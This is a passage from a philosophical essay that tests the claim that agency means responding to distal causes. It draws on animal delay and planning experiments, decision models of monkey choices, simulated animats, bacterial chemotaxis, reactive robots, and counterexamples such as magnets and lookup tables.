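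Hunter's results also make it harder to hold that agency comes in degrees according to how remote the causes are. The dogs managed delays twelve times as long as the raccoons did, but only the raccoons could manage without pointing. Ranking the two species by length of delay would put the dogs first, while ranking them by whether they need to point would put the raccoons first, and neither seems to be a ranking of agency.

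### Contingency and freedom from immediacy

Neuroscientists have more recent terms for what Hunter was looking for. *Decision-Making and Consciousness*, a chapter of the textbook *Principles of Neural Science*, identifies two kinds of flexibility as the rudiments of cognition. The first, contingency, means that a stimulus does not determine an action as it does in a reflex. A driver who sees a gap in the traffic may pull out, wait to see whether the next car slows down, or decide not to go. The second, freedom from immediacy, means that some of what happens between stimulus and action runs on its own time scale, independently of changes in the surroundings and the moment-by-moment control of the body.

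Contingency is close to the proposal's first claim, that the immediate situation does not determine what an agent does. Freedom from immediacy also involves a delay before acting, but the delay can be short. An animal that assesses a scene for half a second before choosing has some of this freedom, even if nothing earlier affects its choice.

The chapter presents both kinds of flexibility as marks of cognition, not of agency. Swimming, walking, feeding and grooming also have branch points, but these routines mostly run in a set order and at the pace of nerve signals. Yet few people would say a fish stops being an agent while it swims. Rats, raccoons, monkeys and children are all agents on most views, so experiments that compare them can show that agents differ in how far they can act apart from a present stimulus, but not that this ability makes them agents.

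The chapter defines a decision as a commitment to a proposition, action or plan, based on sensory evidence (the present), memory (the past) and expected outcomes (the future). The commitment is provisional and need not lead to any movement. A particular experiment may test only one of these three bases.

An experiment on touch shows how easily one can mistake which past events a judgment depends on. Vernon Mountcastle trained monkeys to feel a vibration of 20 cycles per second on a fingertip, wait a few seconds, and then judge whether a second vibration was faster or slower. He found no neurons that carried the first vibration's frequency through the delay, although the task seems to require remembering it. The cells he recorded responded only while the vibration lasted.

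Since the first vibration was always the same, a monkey could have ignored it and compared the second one with a standard learned over weeks of training. Ranulfo Romo and colleagues later varied the first vibration from trial to trial, so the monkeys had to remember it. The researchers found neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, whose firing during the delay rose or fell with the frequency the monkey had just felt.

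### Deciding about moving dots

William Newsome made the comparison easier to study by using sight instead of touch. A monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots, judges whether they are drifting left or right overall, and answers by moving its eyes to a target on that side. Each dot appears briefly, then reappears about 40 milliseconds later, either a short distance away in the direction of the drift or at a random place. The percentage of dots that move together, called the coherence, ranges from 100, where the answer is obvious, to zero, where there is no right answer.

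In one version of the task, the experimenter decides how long the monkey can look at the dots. Joshua Gold and Michael Shadlen analysed 45,511 such trials from two monkeys. When about half the dots moved together, the monkeys made no errors once they had watched for more than about 200 milliseconds. With weaker motion, their accuracy kept improving with viewing times up to 700 milliseconds but never became perfect. The monkeys seemed to add what they learned in each tenth of a second to what they had learned before.

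In another version, the monkey answers whenever it is ready, and it takes longer when the motion is weaker. A simple model accounts for this. Imagine a marker that starts at zero and moves up or down every millisecond according to the latest evidence, which is noisy. When the marker reaches +B, the monkey answers "right", and when it reaches −B, it answers "left". If c is the coherence and k measures how sensitive the monkey is to motion, the marker drifts towards the correct side by kc per millisecond on average. With noise of variance 1 per millisecond, the probability of a correct answer is

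p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2kcB))

and the average response time is

t = (B / kc) tanh(kcB) + tₙ

where tₙ is the time taken up by everything except the decision, such as sending signals from the eye and starting the eye movement. The following table uses invented values to show how the model behaves.

| Average drift, kc | Threshold, B | Correct answers | Decision time, without tₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 88% | 305 ms |
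| 0.05 | 30 | 95% | 543 ms |
| 0.025 | 20 | 73% | 370 ms |
| 0 | 20 | 50% | 400 ms |

Raising the threshold makes the decision slower but more accurate. When Shadlen and his colleagues fitted the model to the monkeys' response times, the same values of k and B closely predicted how often the monkeys answered correctly.

The model makes two aspects of freedom from immediacy precise. First, the threshold is part of the monkey's internal state, so a cautious monkey and a hasty one can watch the same dots and answer at different times. Second, the marker adds up evidence, so the answer depends on dots that have already disappeared, not just the last few before the eyes move.

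Whether those earlier dots count as distal causes depends on how long the present lasts. If it lasts only as long as a signal takes to pass through the monkey, roughly tₙ, the dots from early in a slow decision belong to the past. But the whole trial lasts less than a second, so if the present lasts a full second, the monkey is responding to its immediate situation. The experiment is better evidence that a response can depend on stimuli spread over time than that it can depend on remote ones.

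Noise also accounts for part of the variation. People and animals make different decisions when they see exactly the same evidence again. *Decision-Making and Consciousness* treats any variation in the brain's representation of the evidence as noise if it causes errors. This noise helps a monkey pass the weak test of causal disconnectedness, but not the stronger one.

### A choice held before the movement

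Brain recordings show part of what happens during the wait. Shadlen and his colleagues studied neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, which receives visual signals and sends signals to areas that control eye movements. To select suitable neurons, they briefly flashed a target to one side of a monkey and made the monkey wait before looking there. Some neurons kept firing throughout the delay, after the target had disappeared and before the eyes moved, so their firing was not simply a response to the target or a command to move the eyes.

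Jamie Roitman and Shadlen then recorded 54 such neurons while monkeys judged moving dots. From about 200 milliseconds after the motion began, the average activity rose if the monkey was going to choose the target the neuron represented, and fell if it was going to choose the other. It rose faster when the motion was stronger. About 100 milliseconds before the eyes moved towards the neuron's target, the activity reached roughly the same level whether the decision had been quick or slow, which is consistent with the threshold in the model.

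While a monkey watched the dots, Gold and Shadlen passed a weak current through its frontal eye field, another region that helps control the eyes, and this made the eyes jump. The jump bent slightly towards the target the monkey was about to choose, and it bent more when the motion had been stronger or the monkey had watched for longer. The brain was therefore preparing the movement while it was still weighing the evidence.

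A decision need not be linked to a particular movement, though. In a variation, the monkey had to look at a red target for rightward motion and a green one for leftward motion, and it learned where the targets were only after it had judged the motion. The forced eye movements then no longer revealed the choice. The monkey must have held its decision in some other form, perhaps as the rule "look at the red one". Such a decision is more like an intention than a half-prepared movement is, because the monkey has settled what to do before it knows which movement will achieve it.

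However, recording from a neuron cannot show that the animal relies on it. Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) temporarily silenced the lateral intraparietal area in monkeys performing the dots task and found no measurable effect on their decisions. Silencing an area that processes visual motion made the monkeys much worse at the task. The lateral intraparietal area may therefore reflect a decision that other parts of the brain can make without it. The behavioural evidence that a past cue guides a later choice still stands, but the result leaves open which part of the internal state carries the cue's influence.

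### Preparing for a later need

A monkey waiting to move its eyes wants a reward now and will make the movement within seconds. Planning for the future seems to require more, because the animal has to prepare for a situation that has not yet occurred. The best-known tests of such planning use birds that hide food and animals that save tools.

Caroline Raby and colleagues, in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007), let jays learn that they would get breakfast in one compartment of their cage but not in another. Each bird spent three mornings in each compartment. The food was powdered, so the birds could not store it. Then one evening the experimenters unexpectedly gave the birds whole pine nuts and places to hide them in both compartments. The birds hid about three times as many nuts in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast. They had never been able to store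 food there before, so earlier rewards for storing it could not explain their choice.

A bird might still prefer to hide food in a place it associates with hunger, without expecting to wake up there. A further experiment made this explanation less likely. Both compartments provided breakfast, but one always had peanuts and the other dog kibble. When the jays could store both foods, they tended to put each in the compartment that usually lacked it. However, jays may simply like to spread each kind of food around. They would not need to imagine the next morning to do this, although their behaviour would still depend on what they had eaten in each place on earlier days.

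Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, in *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006), tested five bonobos and five orang-utans. The apes first learned to use a tool to get grapes from an apparatus. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and left the apes with two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones. After a few minutes, each ape had to go to a waiting room for an hour. It could get the grapes afterward only if it had taken a suitable tool to the waiting room and brought the tool back. Apes of both species did this more often than expected by chance, and two apes also did it when the wait lasted 14 hours, overnight.

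Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath adapted the idea for five ravens in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017). The birds learned to open a box with a stone tool, and separately to exchange a token with a person for food. Later they had to pick the tool or token from a tray of distracting objects while the box or the trading partner was absent. They chose correctly in roughly four out of five trials when they had to wait 15 minutes, and at least as often when the wait was 17 hours. They also often chose the tool over a smaller piece of food they could eat immediately.

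### Could ordinary learning produce the same choices?

Johan Lind argued in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) that the ape and raven results do not require planning in the usual sense. His computer model learns the value of responding to a stimulus in a certain way, and it also learns the value of the stimulus itself from what follows it. Psychologists call the second process conditioned reinforcement. It is how the click that comes before a treat can itself become rewarding to a dog.

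Suppose the food in a box is worth 10 to a raven, and that each learned value starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of what follows. The raven takes a tool, reaches the box with it, and gets the food. After one success, being at the box with the tool is worth 5. On the second trial, taking the tool leads to a situation worth 5, so the value of taking it rises to 2.5. The raven gets food again, which raises the value of being at the box with the tool to 7.5. On the third trial, the value of taking the tool rises to 5. With further training both values approach 10, so the raven learns to prefer the tool to a piece of food worth 3 without ever considering what will happen tomorrow.

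Lind simulated both studies and found that the model reproduced the main patterns in the results. He concluded that associative learning could not be ruled out as a complete explanation of them. In this model, the long delay hardly matters to the choice because the tool is in front of the bird when it chooses, and its learned value is enough to make the bird take it. The animal's past gave the tool that value, and the sight of the tool triggers the response, as the light triggers the lever press of Dretske's rat.

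This reply is a much bigger problem for the proposal's third claim, about plans, than for its second, about past experience. If Lind is right, the ravens' choices still depend on what happened to them days or weeks before. An untrained raven looking at the same tray would not share their preference for the tool. But the experiments would no longer show that the birds represent a future occasion and choose in order to prepare for it.

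Some experiments are designed so that a tool's general value is less likely to explain why an animal chose it. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Markus Boeckle and colleagues showed crows a baited apparatus, offered them five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Different kinds of apparatus required different tools. The crows took the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen, and ignored both tools that had been useful before and a less attractive piece of food.

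A crow that always preferred the most valuable tool would choose the same one whatever the apparatus. To choose correctly, a crow had to combine what it had seen five minutes earlier with what it had learned about tools. A defender of associative learning could reply that the crow had learned to associate each remembered apparatus with a tool. But this explanation would still meet the distal criterion, because the choice would be partly caused by an apparatus that was no longer present. It would leave open whether the crow was also thinking about the future.

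### Tools that act at a distance

Humans may differ from other animals more in where their actions take effect than in how long they can wait. Peter Gärdenfors and Marlize Lombard argue in *Agency at a distance* (2025) that animals use tools only as extensions of their own bodies, whereas humans also use tools that act at a distance in space and time. A chimpanzee holds on to its twig while fishing for termites, but an archer lets go of the arrow before it reaches the deer, and someone who sets a snare may be asleep when it closes.

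Gärdenfors and Lombard argue that such tools require people to learn new kinds of connections between causes and effects. The central step is learning to work backwards from an effect to the cause that would produce it. An archer, for example, starts with where the arrow should land and has to find the right aim. General constraints make this easier. Within the usual range, a more distant target calls for a higher aim, and a small change in aim changes where the arrow lands only a little, so the archer can estimate the aim for a distance not yet tried. They hold that causal thinking can reach further in space and time only with mental simulation, which predicts the effects of an action.

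An ape that saves a tool overnight does not refute their claim. It prepares long before the reward, but it still holds the tool while using it, so the tool acts close to its hand. Their claim is therefore about distal effects, which Wentworth's account requires for optimization, more than distal causes. It also describes a difference in how humans and other animals learn about causes. Making that difference the boundary of agency would exclude both the ape with its twig and the jay with its pine nuts.

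## Simple systems: simulated agents, bacteria and robots without memory

Researchers can trace every cause in a simulated creature with eight on-off parts, and they can come close for a bacterium. Nobody can do this for the brain of an ape that saves a tool overnight. Simple systems therefore let researchers see exactly what memory contributes to an action and test how little memory could be enough for agency.

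### A brain with eight parts

In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved small simulated agents called animats and worked out what caused each movement. An animat's brain has up to eight nodes, each on or off: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes between them. At every step, fixed rules encoded in the animat's genome determine the new state of each hidden node and motor.

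The animat is three squares wide and moves along the bottom of a grid while a block falls from the top, drifting left or right. It has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. It has a sensor at each end of its body, with one square between them, and each sensor is on whenever part of the block is directly above it, at any height.

Each population began with 100 animats with random genomes. In every generation, the program scored them by the percentage of blocks they handled correctly, gave those with higher scores a higher chance of reproducing, and mutated the offspring. Juel and colleagues ran 50 populations for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions.

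| Condition | Sensors | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Runs that reached 80 per cent success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |

The conditions differ in how much the animat has to remember. In the baseline, a block of size 3 turns on both sensors at once when it is directly overhead, and a block of size 1 never does, so the animat can tell them apart from a single reading. An animat with one sensor has to combine readings from several steps. In the hard task, the animat can distinguish sizes 1 and 2 from sizes 3 and 4 with a single reading, but it must treat size 1 like size 4, so it also needs earlier readings. Even the baseline requires some memory, because a single reading doesn't show which way the block is drifting.

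### Tracing an action back

To find the cause of a motor's state, the method considers every combination of sensors and hidden nodes one step earlier. For each combination, it calculates how much the motor's state raises the probability that those nodes were in the state they were actually in. Simplified, the causal strength in bits is

α = log₂ [p(x | y) / p_cut(x | y)]

where x is the earlier state, y is the motor's state, and p_cut is the probability after cutting the connection between them at its weakest point. The combination with the highest α is the actual cause.

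In one example, an animat moves right because its left motor is off and its right motor is on. The joint state of the two motors can also have its own cause if it carries information that their separate states do not. Juel and colleagues then divide each α equally among the nodes in the cause, which gives the last two columns.

| State to explain | Actual cause, one step earlier | α | Sensor part | Hidden part |
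|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left motor off | Sensor 2 on, hidden node D on | 1.415 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Right motor on | Sensor 2 on, hidden nodes B and C off | 0.415 | 0.138 | 0.277 |
| Both together | Sensor 2 on, hidden nodes B and C off | 0.415 | 0.138 | 0.277 |

The hidden nodes account for about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits, or 56 per cent. This share is a convention, because the method does not measure how strongly the sensor or the hidden nodes would have acted alone. A node can also be a cause by being off, as this example shows. Sensor 1 is connected to both motors but does not contribute to the movement at this step, but it helps cause the animat to make the same movement 17 steps later.

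Juel and colleagues then pool all the nodes in these causes (here sensor 2 and hidden nodes B, C and D) and look for the causes of their joint state one step earlier. They repeat this until only sensors are left, which means the action came entirely from outside, or until they have gone back 15 steps.

The devices from the section on formal theory show why the extra steps matter. The direct cause of the repeater's output is a stored coin toss, so its action is 100 per cent internal on the direct measure. The only cause one step further back is its sensor, where the chain ends. The keeper tossed its own coin once and has output the result ever since. Its stored value causes itself at every step, so its chain always reaches the limit. A long chain therefore does not prove agency, and neither does a long delay.

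### Memory in place of a sensor

Juel and colleagues compared the two harder conditions with the baseline. For the one-sensor condition, they mainly used the 11 runs in which evolution succeeded.

| Measure, compared with the baseline | One sensor | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden share of direct causes | Higher | Similar |
| Number of nodes in direct causes | Lower | Higher |
| Hidden share of the whole chain | Higher | Not higher |
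| Length and complexity of the chain | Higher | Higher |

The chains were longer in both conditions that required more memory. But the hard task did not increase the hidden nodes' share, because the animats relied more on both their sensors and their hidden nodes. The direct causes of their actions also involved more nodes. Juel and colleagues attribute this to the task's need for context, since how an animat should respond to one reading depends more on everything else it has registered.

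Juel and colleagues argue that the longer chains do not simply reflect bigger networks. Animats in the difficult conditions also evolved more connections among their hidden nodes, but the density of connections into the motors hardly differed between conditions, while the causal strengths did. Juel and colleagues leave open whether the cause of a cause is always itself a cause, so a chain may include events that did not, strictly speaking, cause the movement.

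The comparison between the baseline and the one-sensor condition is awkward for anyone who thinks agency increases with independence from the present surroundings. Both groups had the same task, and evolution found good solutions far more often with two sensors, yet the animats with one sensor had the higher hidden share. If that share measured agency, removing a sensor would have produced animats with more agency. A defender could reply that an animat that copes with poorer information is less dependent on its surroundings at each moment. This is true, but the animat is using memory to do what a second sensor could have done, and it is hard to see why using memory should involve more agency than using a sensor.

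Juel and colleagues use "agent" loosely, for anything that can sense and interact with its environment, and they decided in advance which nodes belonged to the animat. They also suggest a stricter definition, from earlier work by their co-author Larissa Albantakis, in which an agent is an open physical system that defines and maintains its own stable causal borders and can perform actions that causally originate within it. To find the borders, they propose using integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that measures how far a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. If this worked, an observer would no longer have to choose whether the shopper's list is part of the shopper. Agency would then require self-maintained borders as well as internal causation, and the animats would probably fail the first requirement, because the program maintains their nodes and the animats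 do nothing to maintain them.

### A bacterium's recent past

A bacterium's border is more plausibly its own, since the bacterium builds and repairs its membrane. *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line, called a run, until it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Where food is unevenly spread, it drifts towards higher concentrations, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, explained why this is surprising. A bacterium is about two thousandths of a millimetre long, and in a typical gradient the concentrations at its two ends differ by one part in 10,000. When the chemical is scarce, there may be only about 60 molecules near each end, and that number randomly varies by about eight, so a cell could hardly find its way by comparing the concentrations at its front and back.

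A bacterium could instead compare the present concentration with an earlier one. To test this, Macnab and Koshland built a device that moved *Salmonella* bacteria from one uniform concentration of serine, an amino acid that attracts them, to another in about a fifth of a second. When observation began, the concentration was the same all around each cell. Cells that compared the concentrations at their two ends would therefore swim normally, while cells that compared the present concentration with an earlier one would swim as if they were in a gradient.

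| Change in serine (millimoles per litre) | Swimming just afterwards | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal, with occasional tumbles | No change to recover from |
| From 0 to 0.76 | Unusually smooth and straight | Up to 5 minutes for some increases |
| From 1 to 0.24 | Erratic, with frequent tumbles | 12 seconds |

In a blind test, two observers correctly identified the type of change in all 15 trials.

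The stronger test of causal disconnectedness requires this kind of intervention. Cells that had spent a long time at any steady concentration between 0 and 1 swam normally, so a concentration of 0.76 does not by itself cause smooth swimming. Cells that had just come from 0 to 0.76 did swim smoothly. Cells in the same surroundings can therefore behave differently because of their past.

When a cell swims towards food, the concentration rises and the cell tumbles less often, so it keeps going for longer. When it swims away, it tumbles more often. Its past affects when it turns but not its new direction, which is random. For this reason, Macnab and Koshland considered it misleading to call the tumbling an "avoidance response".

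Their large, sudden changes did not show how much of the past a cell uses in ordinary conditions. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured this in *E. coli* with smaller stimuli. They found that cells compare conditions over the past four seconds. The latest second counts positively, the three seconds before it count negatively, and the cell responds to the difference. The table applies a simplified version of this rule, with equal weights within each period, to three cells all now at a concentration of 5.

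| Last four seconds | Average over the latest second | Average over the three seconds before | Difference | Tumbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Normal |
| Rising by 1 per second | 4.5 | 2.5 | +2 | Less frequent |
| Falling by 1 per second | 5.5 | 7.5 | −2 | More frequent |

The cell stores its record of the past as chemical modifications on its receptor proteins (NWO-I, *Dynamics of a microbe's memory revealed by light*, 2010). Segall and colleagues also tested mutants that could not add or remove these modifications properly. The mutants weighted the latest second much as ordinary cells do, but made no short-term comparisons.

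### How far back is far enough?

Four seconds ago is arguably remote for a bacterium. One reasonable minimum for the length of the present is the time a signal takes to pass through the system. *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli*, a thesis on the same kind of tethered cells, puts the average delay before they respond at 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, so the cell's memory reaches back 20 to 40 times as far. Hunter's rats managed a delay of at most 10 seconds, so a cut-off that excluded the bacterium but included the rats would look arbitrary.

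Depending on causes further in the past would not necessarily help a bacterium. In another strain of mutants, Segall and colleagues found that the weighting of past concentrations extended back at least 40 seconds. Another thesis, *Chemotactic Responses of Tethered Bacteria*, reports that normal cells respond most strongly to changes that last about as long as a run. This makes sense, because a cell can learn little about whether its present direction is a good one from a concentration many runs ago. The mutants depend on causes ten times as remote as normal cells do, but nobody would conclude that they have ten times as much agency.

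The bacterium is an agent under a literal reading of the distal criterion. Limiting the criterion to the individual's own past doesn't change this, since the last four seconds are part of the cell's own past.

Some biologists and philosophers would welcome this result. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, connect agency with a kind of self-control that lets organisms act independently of their environments. *Natural Agency* (2017) holds that the activities of single-celled organisms are too adaptive for them to be mere machines, but that attributing full cognition to them goes too far. On this view, a bacterium could be a modest kind of agent.

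DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, are more sceptical. They criticise the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Chemotaxis supports their scepticism, because biologists can explain much of it in those terms. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise* calculates how a cell should weight its recent past to do well both soon after it starts moving and in the long run. The result closely matches the curve Segall and colleagues measured.

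The simplicity of the bacterium's memory is another problem for the distal criterion. Macnab and Koshland proposed that the attractant might act on two enzymes with opposing effects, one quickly and one slowly, so that the difference between them reflects the change in concentration. An electronic circuit that subtracts a slow average from a fast one would depend on its past in the same way, but few people would call it an agent. Anyone who thinks the bacterium is an agent and the circuit is not must be relying on something other than this dependence, such as the cell's ability to maintain itself or how it uses the comparison.

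### Does a bacterium deliberate?

In the draft paper *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Desmond (2023) looks for this missing element in how an organism resolves conflicts between its goals. He accepts that a bacterium swimming towards food has a goal, but argues that this doesn't make it the cause of its own behaviour. If natural selection built a mechanism that turns certain inputs into certain movements, then selection determined the behaviour in advance, much as a designer determines what a robot lawnmower will do.

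He writes the relation as B = f(Γ), where Γ is a combination of sensory inputs and B is the resulting behaviour. If f amounts to a set of commands, selection could have provided them all. This is still true if the cell has memory, because it could also have inherited a rule that takes in the last four seconds of input instead of the present instant. So memory, which lets the bacterium meet the distal criterion, does nothing to make it an agent on Desmond's view.

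Desmond models agency on deliberation, which means weighing several goals with no outcome settled beforehand and then deciding. He contrasts a judge who weighs everything about a case with one who only applies a formula, such as cutting the sentence by 25 per cent if three criteria are met. Whoever wrote the formula did the deliberating for the second judge. In nature, a gazelle that sees a lion approaching may hesitate between feeding and fleeing. If its inherited goals favour neither option in that situation, the gazelle has to break the tie itself.

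A bacterium can be in a similar position. *E. coli* has receptors for many chemicals. Serine and aspartate attract it, while leucine and some metal ions repel it. When its receptors give opposing signals, it pauses. For Desmond, there is reason to say that the cell decided what to do next if only its particular circumstances can explain what it does. If an inherited rule determines how it leaves the pause, natural selection has again fixed the response in advance.

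Desmond mentions two findings that make the second answer possible. How strongly a chemical attracts bacteria is only loosely related to how much it helps them grow, so chemotaxis is not simply a mechanism for finding the best food. The receptors also form clusters in which they influence one another, and the arrangement of a cluster might be unique to the cell. Even so, he uses chemotaxis to illustrate his model and declines to say whether bacteria really deliberate. He also rejects the question of whether an organism is an agent, because he thinks agency belongs to particular pieces of behaviour.

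Deliberation is hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose two cells pause in the same mixture of chemicals and leave in different directions. If a difference in their receptors explains why, a sceptic will say that each cell followed an inherited rule with different inputs. If nothing explains why, the difference was random, and Desmond agrees that a random choice is not deliberation. He could answer that some explanations depend so much on one cell's circumstances that no general rule is worth stating, but then whether the cell deliberated seems to depend on how good biologists are at finding rules.

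The distal criterion might help here. If something earlier in its life caused one of the cells to leave in a certain direction, the cell's own history would have broken the tie. Selection could still have supplied the general rule for using that history, but not the history itself.

### Robots that only react

A bacterium needs memory to follow a gradient partly because it is so small. A larger body can carry two sensors and compare their readings at the same moment. *A robotic model of efficient prey finding in the gleaning bat* describes a robot arm with two artificial ears that searches for a model dragonfly among leaves. When the robot hears a strong enough echo, it turns until the echo is equally loud in both ears and then moves forward. If the echo becomes too weak, it goes back to exploring partly at random. The robot doesn't need to work out where each leaf is. Its left-right steering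 uses only the present echo, yet an observer would see the arm seek out its prey.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this style of design famous in the 1980s. He built robots from layers of simple behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, wandering and heading for distant places. Each layer connected sensors fairly directly to motors, and higher layers could override lower ones. The usual approach at the time was to give a robot a map of its surroundings and a planner that used the map to choose each movement. Brooks's robots had no central component that combined all the sensor information and chose the robot's actions, though some were not strictly memoryless, since their modules could contain timers and a few internal states.

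A purely reactive robot can follow a wall. Suppose it has a touch sensor on its right side and one rule: veer left if the sensor is touching something, and otherwise veer right. The robot drifts right until it touches the wall, veers away until it loses contact, and drifts right again, so it travels along the wall in a series of small curves. If someone nudges it slightly away from the wall, it curves back. It also follows the wall around corners.

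Nothing in the robot represents a wall or a route. Its earlier movements affect its current one only by changing where it is, and so what it touches. Its position partly takes the place of memory, just as the direction of a rat's nose preserved Hunter's cue. Once we know whether the sensor is touching anything, the past adds no information about the next turn, so the robot scores 0 on both tests of causal disconnectedness.

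A reactive system can look as if it has a memory. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of locomotor decisions in Drosophila melanogaster* used simulations to study how fruit flies choose which way to turn in a Y-shaped maze. When the simulated flies tended to follow walls, even their position back at the dead end of an arm helped predict their next turn. But the simulation still could not reproduce the pattern in which real flies crossed the middle of the arm, which suggested that the real flies had a short-term memory. Researchers can thus look for behaviour that remains unexplained after they account for any information carried by the animal's position.

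### Do people need a decision-maker?

In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, the neuroscientist Thomas James (2026) uses a wall-following robot to argue against the idea that deciding is a separate stage between sensing and acting. Rolf Pfeifer and Paul Verschure built the robot in the early 1990s. James describes two of its reflexes: it turns towards a target when it detects one, and it backs up and turns away when it hits something. In an ordinary space it gets around without following walls. But when most of the targets are in small alcoves along the walls, it begins to follow them, although no part of it is dedicated to following walls.

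Pfeifer and Verschure's design also let experience strengthen connections between the robot's sensors and its reflexes, so some of its wall-following may have been learned and therefore have depended on memory. This doesn't weaken James's argument, since a robot can learn without having a decision-maker, but it makes the touch-sensor robot the better test of the distal criterion.

James suggests that people may work in a similar way. In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, he says the robot "just senses its environment and moves around accordingly", yet it looks as if it has a strategy. He thinks human behaviour is also simpler to explain without a central controller. Such a controller would also explain little, because we would then have to explain how it decided what to do.

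He also holds that decisions do not cause actions. He compares a decision to an object's centre of gravity, which changes when part of the object moves but cannot itself move anything. In his view, activity in the nervous system produces both the action and the experience of deciding, which is why the two occur together.

Someone who believes the mind is entirely physical can reply to this argument that a decision is a pattern of brain activity, and so can cause an action like any other physical event. The robot also shows only that some purposeful-looking behaviour is possible without a decision process. In the moving-dot experiments, monkeys judged the motion before they knew where the coloured targets would appear, and had to keep something in mind until then. A device that reacted only to its present input could not have done this.

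James could accept that the monkeys' brains held some trace of the judgement and still deny that it was a decision, but the distal criterion requires only the trace. He says that people look for starters at the top of an unfamiliar menu because earlier experience has physically changed their brains. He therefore accepts that the past affects what people do, although he rejects a separate decision-maker.

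### Is the reactive robot an agent?

The touch-sensor robot is arguably an agent. It corrects its movements when something disturbs them, which resembles what Frankfurt called guidance. If James is right, the lack of a separate decision-maker can't count against it, because people lack one too. Some animals seem to move in much the same way. *Deciding Which Way to Go* reports that cockroaches in a brightly lit arena generally followed the walls by a touch-and-turn rule. When they left a wall, they did not appear to be using a map or a long-term strategy to head for the shelter. Anyone who is confident that a cockroach is an agent while it does this has a reason to take seriously the idea that the robot is one too. If the robot is an agent, responding to distal causes is not necessary for agency.

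The opposing view is that the robot has no goal of its own. If someone swapped the wires to its wheels, it would veer away from the wall when it should veer towards it, and would never correct the mistake. A cockroach, by contrast, has abilities that it may not be using at the moment, including some capacity to learn. On this view, observers see a purpose in the robot's path because its rule happens to suit the room, or because its designer chose the rule for a purpose.

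Even someone who prefers this answer need not conclude that memory is what the robot lacks. Suppose an engineer adds a component that delays each reading from the touch sensor by one second. The robot's turns now depend on what it touched a second ago, so it passes the stronger test, but it follows the wall less well, scraping along it before turning away and straying further before coming back. If the engineer instead made the robot record whether its turns bring it back to the wall, and reverse its rule when they don't, the robot would also depend on its past, and it would recover after someone swapped its wires.

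## Counterexamples: whether the criterion can serve as a definition

The wall-following robot with the delayed touch sensor depends on its past, which makes it worse at following walls. Many ordinary objects also depend on their past, but nobody considers them agents, so a definition of agency has to exclude them.

### Objects that keep a record

A hard magnet keeps the direction of the last strong field that acted on it. Suppose a small bar flips to north in any field above +3 units, flips to south in any field below −3, and otherwise stays as it is. Two such bars now lie in the same weak field of +1. Last year one was in a field of +5 and the other in a field of −5, so one attracts the end of a compass needle that the other repels. If the earlier field was equally likely to be +5 or −5, the bar scores 1 bit on the stronger test, just as the delay line does. Lava is also magnetized by the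 Earth's field as it cools, and some rocks have kept the direction of that field for millions of years.

In *A Matter of Time*, a theoretical paper on agency in living things, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) describe some chemical reaction systems as having memory without autonomy. Earlier products affect later reactions, so these systems have a kind of memory, but they don't make or maintain the components that do their work. The magnet also fits this description, since it retains the eff
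of a past field but doesn't maintain itself.

An alarm clock seems to meet all three of the proposal's claims. When it rings at seven, nothing around it in the bedroom makes it ring. It rings because its owner set it the night before, and its ringing is part of her plan to catch a train at eight. A defender will answer that the plan is hers and not the clock's. That is surely right, but the criterion then needs an account of what makes a plan the system's own.

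One repair is to require that the system would use its past differently if the results changed. If the forecasts were wrong every day for a month, the woman with the umbrella would stop relying on them. The clock would keep ringing at seven in an empty house, because nothing that follows from the ringing changes how it uses its setting. The same is true of the magnet and its record. Kenton and colleagues use a similar condition, that an agent would adapt if its actions had different consequences.

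Another repair is to require that the dependence on the past serve one of the system's own goals. On López-Díaz and Gershenson's account, an organism has such goals because it has to keep rebuilding itself, and some courses of events preserve it while others destroy it. This gives it a standard of success that no designer supplied, whereas a thermostat's sensors, variables and standard of success all come from outside. On this account the clock and the magnet have no goals of their own, but a bacterium has at least one. A synthetic system could also qualify if it regenerated itself in a comparable way.

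### An answer for every history

The magnet and the clock can make little use of their past, but a lookup table's output could in principle depend on its past inputs in any way. The table stores every possible sequence of inputs up to some length, with an output for each. At every step, it finds the sequence it has received so far and gives the corresponding output. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence.

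Suppose someone fills in the table with what the woman would do after each possible history. The machine then stops following forecasts after a bad month, because she would. It passes both the test of flexible use and the stronger test, although it only looks up entries in the table.

A machine that stored a response for every possible history of inputs could not exist. With a single yes-or-no input ten times a second, one minute gives 600 inputs and 2⁶⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10¹⁸⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) rely on this kind of limit in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. They hold that an agent must be able to model the world, use that model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. They then ask whether a table that lists an action for every state of the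 environment could replace the model.

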